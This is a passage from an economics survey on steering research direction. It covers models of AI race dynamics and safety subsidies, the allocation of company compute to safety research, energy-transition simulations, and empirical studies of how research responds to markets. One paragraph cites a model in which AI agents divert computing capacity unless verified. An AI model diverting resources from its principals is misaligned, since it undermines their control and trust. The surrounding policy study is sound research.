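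This is the opposite of Gan's result, where better safety research makes companies race faster. The models differ in what safety research achieves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it raises the level of capability that carries no risk, so developers give up less growth by holding back. In Gan's, it reduces the risk at every level without eliminating it at any, so companies gain less by waiting. Most current safety methods are closer to Gan's assumption, because they reduce risk without showing that any level of capability is safe. Subsidizing research that could establish a safe level might therefore slow a race more than subsidizing research that makes risky systems a little less risky.

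Secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals see a new model only when its maker deploys it, a company can build up a lead before anyone responds. With the same growth figures, a discount rate of 6 percent and a risk of 3 percent a year, pacing holds only if the delay before rivals see a new model is shorter than about 13 months. At a risk of 5 percent, the limit is almost five years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator inside each company could shorten the delay.

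*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It finds that the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter racing at all, because it enters every rival's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. That fits a situation where a company can't make itself any safer by waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that waits reduces the danger for itself and everyone else, so a higher risk favours restraint.

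### Choosing a path before the harm is known

The models of racing take the danger as given. In Gans's model of two rival designs, a regulator has to choose between two research paths and may not know which is harmful. Market forces already favour the leading design, so the obvious response is to pay scientists to work on the other one in case the leader proves harmful.

Gans finds that this isn't always right. Suppose each step of progress is worth 100 and a harmful design does damage of 150. After one step, a harmful design has a net value of -50, so the regulator should abandon it. After two steps, its net value is 50. A regulator can therefore insure against bad news either by developing the alternative or by "doubling down" on the leading design until its benefits outweigh the harm.

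The argument for doubling down depends on Gans's assumption that the damage never exceeds the value of two steps. No amount of progress makes up for human extinction, so the argument is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, though it may be useful for harms such as bias or fraud.

People in the model learn whether a design is harmful only by using it. Suppose each design has a 40 percent chance of being harmful. If the whole economy uses the first design for one period and nothing goes wrong, the probability that it is harmful falls to zero. If only half the economy uses it, the probability falls to 25 percent. The probability for the unused design stays at 40 percent. A ban therefore prevents any harm from a design, but it also prevents people from learning that the design is harmless. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman instead assume that society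 learns as time passes, whether or not people use the technology. The best policy is then to adopt it gradually at first and faster later. If the damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason for slower adoption, partly because adoption may be hard to reverse.

For AI, the two assumptions probably apply to different harms. Researchers may be able to find out how a chatbot affects schoolchildren only once children use it, but they can learn something about deception or dangerous skills from tests before release.

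Gans also finds that making companies pay for harm after it happens often works better than restricting research or use in advance. Liability leaves useful designs on the market and makes companies take possible harm into account. It works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, and after a big enough catastrophe there may be no court to sue it in. The case for restrictions or research support in advance is strongest for these harms.

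In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) reach the related conclusion that steering innovation toward technology that raises demand for labour is more valuable when social safety nets are less efficient. As technology makes labour less valuable, the benefit of steering rises at first, but past a critical point it falls and redistribution becomes the better policy. Steering research is thus partly a substitute for dealing with the consequences directly. Nobody can compensate the victims of an extinction, so by the same reasoning steering should be more valuable for catastrophic risk than for wages, if it works.

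### Whose spending a safety grant replaces

Rivalry usually weakens the effect of a safety subsidy but doesn't cancel it. The exception is a modest grant for safety work that a company already funds, because the company can accept the grant and spend less of its own money on that work. Whether the savings go into capabilities depends on whether the company can buy as much compute as it wants.

The two companies that began with 10 units of safety compute and 30 of performance compute, with θ = 2, illustrate this. Each row shows what one company does when both receive the same support.

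| Support for each company | Safety compute | Performance compute | Safety compute paid for by the company | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 30 | 10 | 9.8% |
| 5 free units, more compute for sale | 10 | 30 | 5 | 9.8% |
| 5 free units, no more compute for sale | 11.7 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 10.0% |
| Safety compute at half price, more for sale | 17.3 | 33.4 | 8.7 (in money) | 8.4% |

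When compute is for sale, each company already has as much as it wants for both safety and capabilities at the going price. It therefore responds to the grant by buying five fewer units for safety and keeping the money it saves. The grant benefits its shareholders without changing safety or capabilities.

When chips are scarce, the company keeps using all 40 of its own units and moves 3.3 of them to performance. In effect, two thirds of the safety grant goes to capabilities, and the chance of disaster rises slightly. A larger grant raises it further at first. With a grant of 15 units, the company puts all of its own compute into performance, and the chance of disaster reaches 10.5 percent. It falls below the original 9.8 percent only when the grant exceeds about 18 units, nearly twice what the company originally spent on safety.

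A grant that leaks into capabilities can still reduce risk. With θ at 0.5 and chips still scarce, about 85 percent of the five units goes to performance, but the chance of disaster falls slightly, to 9.6 percent. The grant has in effect become general support for the company, so the cutoff found by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues applies. Such support lowers the risk when AGI arrives in a market with few companies and raises it in a crowded one.

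The half-price offer works better because a company benefits only by doing safety work. The company's own safety spending still falls by 13 percent, and it does 11 percent more performance work because being safer lets it pursue performance more aggressively. If performance had stayed at 30 units, the same safety work would have cut the chance of disaster to 7.5 percent instead of 8.4 percent. Rivalry therefore cancels more than a third of the gain, which is close to the share in Gan's calculations, although both results depend on assumed numbers.

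A funder can avoid the first problem by paying for research that no company would otherwise do, such as shared tests or theory, so that the grant doesn't replace company spending. It can also make a grant conditional on the company maintaining its own safety spending, but that is hard to verify while people disagree about what counts as safety research. Neither approach stops companies from racing faster once the results make their systems safer.

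Market prices can offset some of the benefit of safety spending even without a race. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, companies can pay for verification that makes their AI agents less inclined to divert computing capacity. When they all do, wages rise, which makes the agents' useful work less profitable and partly undoes the improvement. More verification alone therefore doesn't necessarily leave people better off, but a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can, because it reduces diversion without sacrificing useful production. The corresponding policy for safety research would combine the subsidy with a limit on every company's capabilities, so that none could use the savings to go faster.

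## Simulations of how large support must be and how long it must last

How large a subsidy must be, and how many years it must last, depends on how far one technology lags behind the other, how fast research improves it and how much harm comes from waiting. Acemoglu, with different co-authors each time, put numbers for these into two energy models, in 2012 and 2016. Gan has done the same for an AI company dividing its compute. The energy simulations cover decades or centuries, and the AI simulation covers 18 months.

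### The 2012 energy model

Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the initial gap between clean and dirty technology from world energy statistics for 2002 to 2006, when non-fossil sources supplied about a sixth as much energy as fossil fuels. This ratio implies that dirty machines were 2.5 times as good as clean ones if ε = 3, and 1.3 times as good if ε = 10. By the tipping-point formula, a subsidy without a carbon tax would have to last 50 years at ε = 3 and 20 years at ε = 10.

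The two values of ε are illustrative rather than estimated. The simulations also use two discount rates, which measure how much less a planner cares about welfare a year later. The 0.1 percent rate comes from the economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change, and the 1.5 percent rate comes from William Nordhaus's climate models. The simulations define disaster as warming of 6°C.

At ε = 10, the best policy moves all research to clean technology immediately at either discount rate, and clean sources supply 90 percent of energy inputs after 30 years. At ε = 3 with the low discount rate, research also switches immediately, but clean sources take more than a century to reach 90 percent. With the high discount rate, the planner waits until about year 50 to switch research, by which time dirty machines are about six and a half times as good as clean ones. In this case, the carbon tax rises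 for more than 185 years, and the temperature rises for about 300, almost to the disaster level.

The cost of delay varies even more. The table gives it as a percentage of consumption.

| Delay before the best policy starts | ε = 10, low discount rate | ε = 10, high discount rate | ε = 3, low discount rate | ε = 3, high discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.50 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.04 |
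| 20 years | 13.37 | 0.73 | 3.88 | 0.10 |
| 30 years | 16.49 | 0.79 | 5.52 | 0.20 |

The 8.5 percent means that the ten-year delay is as bad as consuming 8.5 percent less in every period, forever. The 0.04 percent measures only the effect of postponing the carbon tax, because in that case the planner wouldn't have moved researchers during the first ten years anyway.

The fortyfold rise in the initial carbon tax when the government can't subsidise research comes from the simulation with ε = 10 and the high discount rate. The multiple is so large partly because the tax is very low when there is a subsidy. Hourcade and colleagues, who programmed the model themselves for their 2011 comment, put the tax with a subsidy at about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide, so the tax without one would be about $400.

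### Objections to the 2012 numbers

Hourcade and colleagues found that the model's other cases need far higher taxes. At ε = 3 with the high discount rate, the tax reaches $400 a tonne after 50 years and takes 23 percent of output, but in their view it still doesn't prevent catastrophic warming. With the low discount rate, the tax starts at $45 a tonne, rises, and stays in place for more than 150 years.

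Even in the favourable case, ε = 10, economic growth falls from 2 percent a year to 0.5 percent in the first decade, and the slow phase lasts 40 years. The 2012 paper concluded that a temporary policy could succeed "without sacrificing (much or any) long-run growth". This is true in the model because growth eventually recovers, but the transition would still be painful for people who live through it.

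*Modelling the redirection of technical change* (Pottier, Hourcade and Espagne, 2014) argued that such an aggregated model describes an "incorporeal economy" and can't support the policy conclusions drawn from it. The paper also argued that more realistic parameters make the model's results worse.

In their 2011 comment, Hourcade and colleagues conclude that ε is certainly below 1, which would mean that only an end to economic growth could prevent disaster. They point out that in the model, a 1 percent rise in the price of dirty energy cuts demand for it by 1.5 percent if ε is 3 and by 2.4 percent if ε is 10, but studies of petrol find a fall of only 0.3 to 0.6 percent.

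That goes too far, because drivers' response to petrol prices is weak evidence of whether power companies will replace coal plants over several decades, and later estimates of ε for clean and dirty energy are well above 1. If ε were below 1, most researchers should also have been working on clean energy already, without a subsidy. Hourcade and colleagues treat this as evidence against the model, but it could equally be evidence against their value of ε.

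Their objection to the fixed number of scientists is harder to answer. They let people choose between research and production, and calculated how many researchers a planner would want. If the economy grows at 2 percent a year, the planner would want 37 percent of the population to be researchers. If instead a tenth of the population is enough to produce that growth, the planner would raise the share to 47 percent and growth to 8.2 percent. Neither result is plausible, so something must be wrong with how the model values research. This problem doesn't show up in a simulation that fixes the number of scientists, because the planner chooses only where they work.

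The original model lets the atmosphere recover from carbon emissions within a century. Hourcade and colleagues also replaced this assumption with one in which a quarter of emissions stays in the atmosphere forever, and the carbon tax then never falls to zero.

### Climbing the rungs

*Transition to Clean Technology* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016) replaced some of the parts that these critics disliked, but kept the fixed number of scientists. In its model, about a fifth of carbon emissions stays in the atmosphere for thousands of years. The economy makes many products, each with a clean and a dirty version, and whichever version is cheaper after tax takes that product's whole market, so there is no single elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy.

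Each version improves separately in steps, and each step raises its productivity by 6.3 percent. If the clean version is 20 steps behind, it needs about 3.4 times as much labour to make the same product. An inventor who narrows the gap from 20 steps to 19 still has nothing to sell. Research on a lagging technology therefore earns little for a long time, even when it is succeeding. As clean technology catches up in more products, a new invention is more likely to sell, and the research gradually starts to pay for itself.

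A carbon tax shortens the clean version's climb by raising the cost of the dirty version. A 23 percent tax is worth about three rungs, and a 90 percent tax about ten. Breakthroughs also shorten the climb. They make up 4 percent of successful innovations and put the clean version one rung above the dirty one, however far behind it was. The 4 percent figure is the share of new energy patents that quickly attracted more citations than 90 percent of older ones.

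Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the gaps between clean and dirty technology from the patents of 1,576 US firms between 1975 and 2004. Clean technology led in 9 percent of products. In most products dirty technology was only a few rungs ahead, but in 11 percent it led by at least 20. The conversion from patents to rungs is crude, at about 180 patents to a rung, but the firm data are still a much better basis for estimating the gap than the single energy ratio used in 2012.

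Without any policy, clean research soon disappears and the temperature rises by another 11°C in 200 years. The best policy starts with a very high research subsidy, which falls after the first few decades. The carbon tax starts very low, rises to almost 90 percent after 130 years and returns to zero by about year 180. The subsidy comes first because moving researchers early is relatively cheap, while making people buy products whose technology is many steps behind is expensive. Under this policy, fewer than 1 percent of products still use dirty technology after a century.

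Support doesn't have to follow the best schedule exactly. Keeping the research subsidy at 63 percent of costs and the carbon tax at 13 percent is worse than the best policy by only 1 percent of consumption. Paying 63 percent of an inventor's costs affects the choice between technologies about as much as adding 170 percent to profits does in the 2012 model.

However, a subsidy that is too small can achieve almost nothing. The US government paid for 49 percent of research at the clean firms and 11 percent at the dirty ones, a relative subsidy of 43 percent. In the simulations, this subsidy fails to redirect research without a carbon tax, and the eventual welfare loss is close to 100 percent. Adding a 23 percent carbon tax makes research switch quickly and reduces the loss to 1.2 percent. A funder who looked only at the amount of clean research under the subsidy could easily miss how close the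 subsidy was to working.

Relying on taxes alone costs 1.9 percent of consumption in this model, and the tax has to climb above 300 percent.

### Why a long delay can lead to a gentler policy

A 50-year delay costs 1.7 percent of consumption in the 2016 model. The best policy after the delay is gentler than the one the planner would have chosen at the start, because dirty technology has advanced much further by then and a quick switch would require people to give up much more. The planner instead lets the switch take about 300 years.

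This result depends on the model's assumption that each additional tonne of carbon in the atmosphere reduces output by the same percentage, with no threshold for disaster. The planner can therefore always accept a little more warming in exchange for more consumption. When Acemoglu and colleagues made the damage five times as large, the best policy after a 50-year delay became more aggressive than the original one, and the loss from the delay was about 12.5 percent of consumption.

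The case with larger damage is probably the better guide to catastrophic AI risk. But the baseline result suggests how neglect of safety could perpetuate itself. If safety falls far enough behind and people think the harm is moderate, even a planner who weighs costs and benefits correctly may decide that catching up quickly is no longer worthwhile.

### An AI company's compute

The AI Futures Project has proposed that AI companies reserve minimum shares of their compute for customers and for transparent safety research, accept limits on the models they use for research, and keep risk below a monthly ceiling. Gan describes this proposal and asks where the extra compute for safety should come from. In Gan's model, a company divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe without harming customers too much or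 delaying any advance by more than a year.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top experts | 18 months | AI Futures Project scenario |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75%, or 25% in a milder case | AI Futures Project for the 75%; Gan's lower case for the 25% |
| Probability with a 12-month pause at the start | 40% | AI Futures Project figure for a stricter safety regime, which Gan interprets as a pause |
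| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Illustrative, but close to the growth of Anthropic's compute spending in the year to mid-2026 |
| Initial shares of compute | 50% capabilities, 5% safety, 45% customers | Gan's assumption |
| Safety learning that needs no dedicated compute | Half | Gan's assumption |
| Increase in research speed from better AI | Tenfold | Gan's assumption |

The risk figures are assumptions, and in effect so is the usefulness of safety research. Gan chose its productivity to match the fall from 75 to 40 percent during the pause, so each month of work at the original 5 percent share lowers all later hazard by about 8 percent.

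The simulation can show how much a policy changes the assumed risk. The schedule that takes compute only from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, and from 25 to 14 percent in the milder case. Both reductions halve the total hazard over the 18 months.

A much simpler schedule does almost as well. The company puts 26 percent of its compute into safety for the first 12 months and 5 percent for the last six, and the probability falls to 52 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The policy increases safety research without diverting compute from capabilities research, which continues at full speed.

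### Why the extra safety work comes first

Capability rises slowly at first and then very fast, because better models speed up research and compute keeps growing. In Gan's scenario, the first half of the rise takes about 15 of the 18 months. Three quarters of the hazard comes during the second half, in the last three months. Early safety research therefore protects against nearly all of the danger.

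Customers also lose fewer services when the company does safety work early. It starts with an eighth of its final compute, and its early models are worse, so a given share of compute provides fewer services.

The advantage of doing the work early partly depends on a questionable assumption. In the model, how fast safety researchers learn depends on their share of compute, not the amount. They learn as much in a month from 5 percent of compute at the start as from 5 percent at the end, when that share is eight times as much compute. If a larger amount let them learn faster, there would be less reason to do the work early.

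If the company starts six months late and then keeps safety at 26 percent until the end, Gan's formulas give a 56 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 52 percent. Customers lose about 22 percent of their services instead of 11.5 percent.

The assumption that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute matters even more. This half includes what a company learns by studying models it has already deployed. If the share were nine tenths, extra compute would add little, and the year at 26 percent would lower the probability only from 75 to about 70 percent, instead of to 51 percent. Nobody has measured this share, so the 51 percent could be far too optimistic even if the 75 percent were correct.

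Larger programmes reduce the risk further, but with diminishing returns. The table gives the probability of catastrophe under the best schedules that Gan found.

| Services customers give up | Extra safety compute comes only from customers | It may also come from capabilities research, and customers can later use the freed compute | It may also come from capabilities research, but customers can't use the freed compute |
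|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

Slowing capabilities research makes hardly any difference at the smallest budget, but at the largest it halves the remaining risk if customers have no use for the compute freed at the end. Each further cut to customers' compute causes a larger loss, so beyond some point it is better to slow capabilities research as well.

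### Should customers or capabilities research pay?

Moving one percentage point of compute from capabilities research to safety delays the end of Gan's scenario by about three days. It also reduces hazard by 25 percent more than taking the same compute from customers, because the delay gives safety research more time. This benefit outweighs the longer exposure to risk unless safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes.

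Customers also lose from the delay, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that capabilities research frees when it finishes. If they can use all of that compute, their share jumps to 95 percent at that point, and postponing the jump is a large loss. Funding safety from capabilities research then makes customers lose 68 percent more than taking compute from them directly, which is too much for a 25 percent larger reduction in hazard. If customers can't use the freed compute, they lose 6 percent less when safety is funded from capabilities research, which is then clearly the better choice.

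Gan calls the break-even point the funding threshold. At the smallest budget in the table, the funding should come from customers if they will receive more than 63.5 percent of compute after the scenario ends, and from capabilities research if customers will receive less.

The threshold depends on capabilities research's initial share of compute. Losing one percentage point of all compute delays a large research programme less because it is a smaller fraction of what the programme uses. Gan finds that paying for extra safety work should help once capabilities research uses more than 64 percent of all compute, even if customers can use everything that work frees.

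Anthropic is close to this point, judging by its accounts. According to figures Gan takes from the company's stock market filing, serving paying customers took up no more than 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and no more than 27 percent in the first six months of 2026. Gan concludes from the 2026 figures that extra safety compute should come from capabilities research.

The conclusion is plausible but not certain. The 73 percent also includes free users, the company's internal use and some safety research, so capabilities research may still be below 64 percent. The figures measure money rather than compute, and they change quickly. Gan cites estimates that research and development fell from about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025. The same rule could lead to different conclusions for two companies, or for one company in consecutive years.

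The answer also depends on how quickly additional services lose their value to customers. Gan assumes that customers need four times as many services to get twice the value. If they needed sixteen times as many, capabilities research should contribute regardless of what customers can use afterwards. If they needed only about two and a half times as many, the whole contribution should come from customers. Short-run estimates of how demand for AI responds to price favour a contribution from capabilities research, but demand may respond more strongly in the long run.

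### Decades and months

One period in the 2012 energy model lasts five years, more than three times as long as Gan's entire scenario. Much of the difference comes from the assumed speed of research. The 40-year subsidy for a 2:1 gap covers eight improvements that take five years each. If AI cut the time for each improvement to two months, the subsidy would have to last only 16 months.

The energy subsidy can stop once clean research is profitable without it, whereas the extra safety work in Gan's best schedule stops after about 15 months because little time is left for new knowledge to help.

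The shorter horizon leaves much less time for delay. In the most favourable energy case, where 90 percent of the transition takes 30 years, a government could wait ten years and still complete it, at a cost of 0.7 to 8.5 percent of consumption. The equivalent wait in Gan's scenario is six months, and a funder could easily spend that long choosing grants. But the scenario begins only once AI can automate coding, so a funder could also act before then.

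AI companies may be able to redirect their resources faster than energy companies. Hourcade and colleagues point out that large parts of the energy system last more than 50 years, so better clean technology replaces old plants slowly. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which suggests the company could move much of it to safety research almost at once. It could move the compute back just as quickly, so a regulator would have to check how the compute is divided throughout the 18 months.

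## Econometric studies of how research responds to markets, prices and past research

The 2012 energy model assumes that all scientists move to whichever field is more profitable, even if the difference is slight. Economists have found that inventors of medicines, vaccines, energy technology and cars respond far more gradually. The strength of that response affects how large a subsidy a funder needs and whether there is a tipping point.

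### Bigger markets for drugs

A good new drug creates its own sales, so comparing the sales of each type of drug with the number of new drugs of that type does not reliably measure the market-size effect. In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American baby boomers, which drug companies did not cause. Between 1970 and 2000, the market shrank for drugs that young people use and grew for drugs that middle-aged people use. They sorted drugs into 33 categories and calculated how large each market would have been in each five-year period if spending habits at every age had stayed the same.

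Each 1 percent increase in this potential market came with about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs (95 percent confidence interval: about 1.6 to 6 percent). The response was similar for the most innovative drugs, those with a new active ingredient.

A 4 percent increase in new drugs for each 1 percent increase in the potential market seems too large to be true. Acemoglu and Linn explain it by arguing that potential markets change less than actual ones. In a survey of doctors, the actual use of a category's drugs rose by about 4 percent for each 1 percent increase in its potential market, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to use. But the paper acknowledges that part of the extra use may have occurred because doctors had more and better drugs to prescribe. Comparing the growth in new drugs with the growth in use may therefore understate how strongly research responds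 to market size.

The result is also fragile. The estimate for all non-generic drugs falls from 3.8 to 1.8 if small categories count as much as large ones, and to 1.7 if antibiotics are left out. Neither lower figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues found a much weaker response in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2014). They used drug sales in 14 countries between 1997 and 2007 to estimate what each patented drug would earn over its lifetime. They then used population, national income and deaths from each group of diseases to isolate the part of revenue that new drugs hadn't caused. On average across types of disease, a 1 percent increase in revenue led to 0.23 percent more drugs with a new active ingredient. Other versions of the calculation gave between 0.03 and 0.32 percent.

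If new drugs grow in proportion to revenue, doubling their number takes twice the revenue. At 0.23, it takes about 20 times the revenue.

Dubois and colleagues also collect earlier estimates, which vary almost as widely.

| What grew by 1 percent | What responded | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Potential US market, because of ageing | New non-generic drugs | 4% |
| Market size, because Medicare began covering prescriptions | Early-stage clinical trials | 2.8% |
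| Years of healthy life lost to a disease | Drug launches worldwide | 1.3% |
| Number of people with a cancer | Chemotherapy regimens | 0.58% |
| Expected US price of a new drug | Drugs in development | 0.5% |
| Lifetime revenue in 14 countries | Drugs with a new active ingredient | 0.23% |

Some of the variation comes from what the researchers counted. Trials should respond more strongly than approvals, because a company can start more trials without finding proportionally more drugs that work. Competition and the difficulty of research also matter, because as a market grows, more companies enter it, push down one another's prices and use up the easier discoveries. Dubois and colleagues object that a response of 4 would mean drugs become cheaper to discover as companies discover more of them. The objection isn't quite fair, because the 4 refers to the potential market, not to revenue. After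 the correction for actual use, the disagreement is still large, at roughly 1 versus 0.23.

The two studies' dollar estimates differ less. Dubois and colleagues estimate that one additional drug requires about $2.5 billion in extra lifetime sales. A rough calculation in *Market Size in Innovation* gives $1.5 billion over 15 years, but it treats the potential market as the actual one. Applying the paper's own conversion would raise the figure to nearly $6 billion.

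Acemoglu and Linn estimate how companies choose among categories, after removing changes that affected all categories at once. Without that adjustment, the estimated response falls from 3.8 to 0.22. (Dubois and colleagues make the adjustment too, so the similarity to their 0.23 is a coincidence.) Other trends explain part of the drop, but it is consistent with a larger market changing the direction of research more than the total amount.

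Companies also seem to look ahead. Approvals of drugs with new active ingredients responded most strongly to market size five years later. Since approval typically comes 10 to 15 years after the research, companies must have anticipated the market 10 to 20 years in advance. A credible promise of future demand can therefore affect research today, as in Greaker and Heggedal's version of the energy model, where scientists consider future taxes.

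### Vaccine policy and promised markets

Governments can enlarge a market much faster than population ageing does. In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, Finkelstein (2004) studied three US policies that raised the expected return on new vaccines against six diseases or groups of diseases. In 1991 the US public health agency recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants. In 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, decided to pay the full cost of flu vaccination. A compensation fund introduced in 1986 protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. All three policies aimed to increase the use of existing vaccines, so any effect on research was a by-product.

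Finkelstein compared the affected diseases with 26 others. The policies added 1.2 to 1.3 new clinical trials per disease each year, compared with an annual rate of about 0.5 before the policies. The increase began about a year after each policy and lasted until at least 1999, when the data ended. After seven years, approvals of new vaccines had also risen.

The response was small in dollar terms. The hepatitis B and flu policies raised expected sales by $518 million and $98 million a year respectively, and each extra dollar of sales led companies to spend about 6 cents more on development. At that rate, a funder who wanted $100 million a year of additional research would have to create a market worth about $1.7 billion a year. The buyers would also get the vaccines, but if a funder wants the research itself, paying for it directly would cost much less.

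The policies had no detectable effect on new animal trials or patents, which reflect earlier stages of research. The data on animal trials are patchy and inventors patent little basic vaccine research, so Finkelstein could have missed a modest effect. But the pattern makes sense if companies already had vaccine candidates they could move into human trials once the market justified the cost. Finkelstein also estimates that the extra research was wasteful for several of the diseases, because the new vaccines would mostly take sales from existing ones.

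The extra vaccine trials apparently didn't displace trials of other vaccines. Clinical trials mainly require money and volunteers, and companies could get more of both. In the energy model, by contrast, every scientist who joins one field has to leave the other.

A funder can also promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. Finkelstein cites the economist Michael Kremer's suggestion that raising expected sales may encourage the development of a particular vaccine better than a research subsidy. Donors tried this for pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia in young children. Five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price that companies would receive for supplying poor countries with a suitable vaccine. Two vaccines were already in late-stage development when the donors announced the plan in 2007, so the commitment mainly tested whether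 a promised market gets companies to build factories and deliver doses. It provides little evidence about whether such a promise can start research where none exists.

### Energy prices and past patents

*Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) used US patents from 1970 to 1994 to study the price effect, and found that higher energy prices led to more energy-saving inventions. Popp also measured how useful existing knowledge was by counting how often later patents cited earlier ones. Where existing knowledge was more useful, there were more inventions as a result, and leaving this out of the estimates made the response to prices look weaker than it was.

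An increase in patents doesn't by itself show that inventors changed direction, since they may have invented more of everything. *Market Size in Innovation* describes a clearer example of a change in direction, taken from work on air conditioners by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical air conditioner sold at the American retailer Sears became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. In the 1980s, the price barely changed, but efficiency improved a lot. The three economists attribute the change to higher energy prices.

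*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, by Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), is the most direct test of the energy model. They collected car patents from 80 countries over several decades and separated clean inventions, such as electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, from dirty ones for petrol and diesel engines. Companies that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, patented more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones, as expected if research changed direction.

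The study also found two kinds of path dependence. Companies' choices between clean and dirty research depended on their own past inventions and on those of others. A car maker with a long record in petrol engines therefore tends to keep working on them. Path dependence makes the switch to clean cars harder to start, but also harder to reverse once it has happened. Aghion and colleagues used their estimates to simulate how much carbon taxes would have to rise before clean technology overtook dirty.

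Patents measure research direction better than sales do, but they are an imperfect proxy, because a minor adjustment to an engine and a major advance in batteries can each count as one patent. Countries with high fuel taxes may also encourage clean cars in other ways, and researchers can't always separate the effects. It is harder still to tell whether clean research would continue if fuel became cheap again. The collapse in natural gas prices after the shale boom comes closer to testing that.

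Path dependence alone doesn't guarantee a tipping point. In the energy model, with ε at 3 and α at one third, a technology that is twice as good earns about 2.5 times as much revenue. Suppose the relative number of inventions is (relative revenue)^σ, where σ is the kind of response that the drug studies measured. Suppose also that inventions become less useful as a technology advances, so that the percentage improvement from each one is proportional to (quality)^(−β). The better technology then pulls further ahead only if

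4σ/3 > β.

If σ is 1, a lead can sustain itself as long as each doubling of quality reduces the improvement per invention by less than 60 percent. If σ is 0.23, the limit is 19 percent. Above the limit, the lagging technology catches up by itself, and the effect of a temporary subsidy gradually disappears. Whether a temporary subsidy has a lasting effect could therefore depend on which of the two drug studies is right.

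In the studies of cars and energy, past inventions help inventors make new ones, which offsets some of the growing difficulty of invention. This makes a lasting effect more plausible, but the studies don't establish that the offset is large enough to produce one.

### What it costs to move a scientist

A subsidy changes the direction of research only if researchers are available and willing to move. Goolsbee (1998) found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that the number of scientists responds little to pay, so much of an increase in government research spending goes into higher wages. Wages rose most in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Estimates that ignore this wage effect may overstate what research policy achieves by 30 to 50 percent, so a programme expected to add 150 researchers might add only 100 to 115.

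Higher wages also make research more expensive for companies that receive no government money, so they do less of it. Goolsbee counts this as a drawback of research policy. For a funder who wants to move researchers out of a particular field, it could be an advantage, but only if employers in that field cut back. If safety grants raise pay for everyone with machine-learning skills, a rich AI company may match the increase while a university department or a hospital loses staff.

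Established scientists are also reluctant to change topic. Kyle Myers studied how scientists responded when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, ran competitions that each set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as childhood brain tumours. He compared each competition's subject with applicants' earlier work and used their decisions to apply to infer how much money would compensate them for changing direction. According to a note by the American Economic Association, similarity to a scientist's existing work mattered much more than the size of the fund.

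Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimates that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to take on a project 30 percent different from their earlier work. None of the agency's common grants provide that much, even though changes of this size are common.

Suppose the same figure applied to AI, and a funder wanted ten university groups that now work on capabilities to take up safety projects 30 percent different from their earlier work. Guaranteed funding would cost $4 million per group, or $40 million in total. If the funder instead held a competition that one group in four wins, each grant would have to be $16 million to have an expected value of $4 million, and funding ten winners would cost $160 million. Guaranteed funding is therefore much cheaper, provided the funder already knows which groups it wants.

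Most of this money also pays for research, so it isn't simply a reward for moving. The two can be separated using the abstract of an earlier draft of the study, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). According to that abstract, moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers calls a small difference, takes four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The usual funding must then be about $330,000 a year. Ten groups would cost about $17 million over five years if they stayed on their own topics and $67 million if they moved, so the change of direction accounts for $50 million.

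Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, finds that the scientists who pursue targeted grants seem to be more productive, perhaps by enough to more than offset the extra cost.

But the change may not last. Myers compared winners and losers whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of the agency's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the funder's chosen subject, but both effects faded after four to five years. A funder who wanted the ten groups to keep working on safety for 20 years might have to pay them four or five times. The later payments could be smaller if the groups' earlier safety work made the next safety project less of a change.

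This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a few years of grants will permanently redirect research, but it doesn't test the energy model's tipping point, because an NIH competition moves only a handful of scientists. When the grant ends, the journals, colleagues and other funders that rewarded the old topic are still there. In the energy model, research becomes self-sustaining only after nearly everyone has moved for long enough to improve the technology.

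Newcomers should be cheaper to redirect than established scientists. Myers attributes the high cost of redirecting scientists to their years of specialised training, and a student who hasn't chosen a speciality has less to give up. Myers also notes that almost no major funder pays scientists just to change topic, since grants nearly always require new results.

### How easily clean energy replaces dirty

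In the energy model, a temporary subsidy can permanently redirect research if ε is above 1, but can avert disaster only if ε is at least 1.5 (with α at one third). Papageorgiou, Saam and Schulte (2017), in *Substitution between Clean and Dirty Energy Inputs*, used industry data from 26 countries to make the first estimates of ε for clean and dirty energy. They found that ε is significantly above 1, which they call favourable for green growth.

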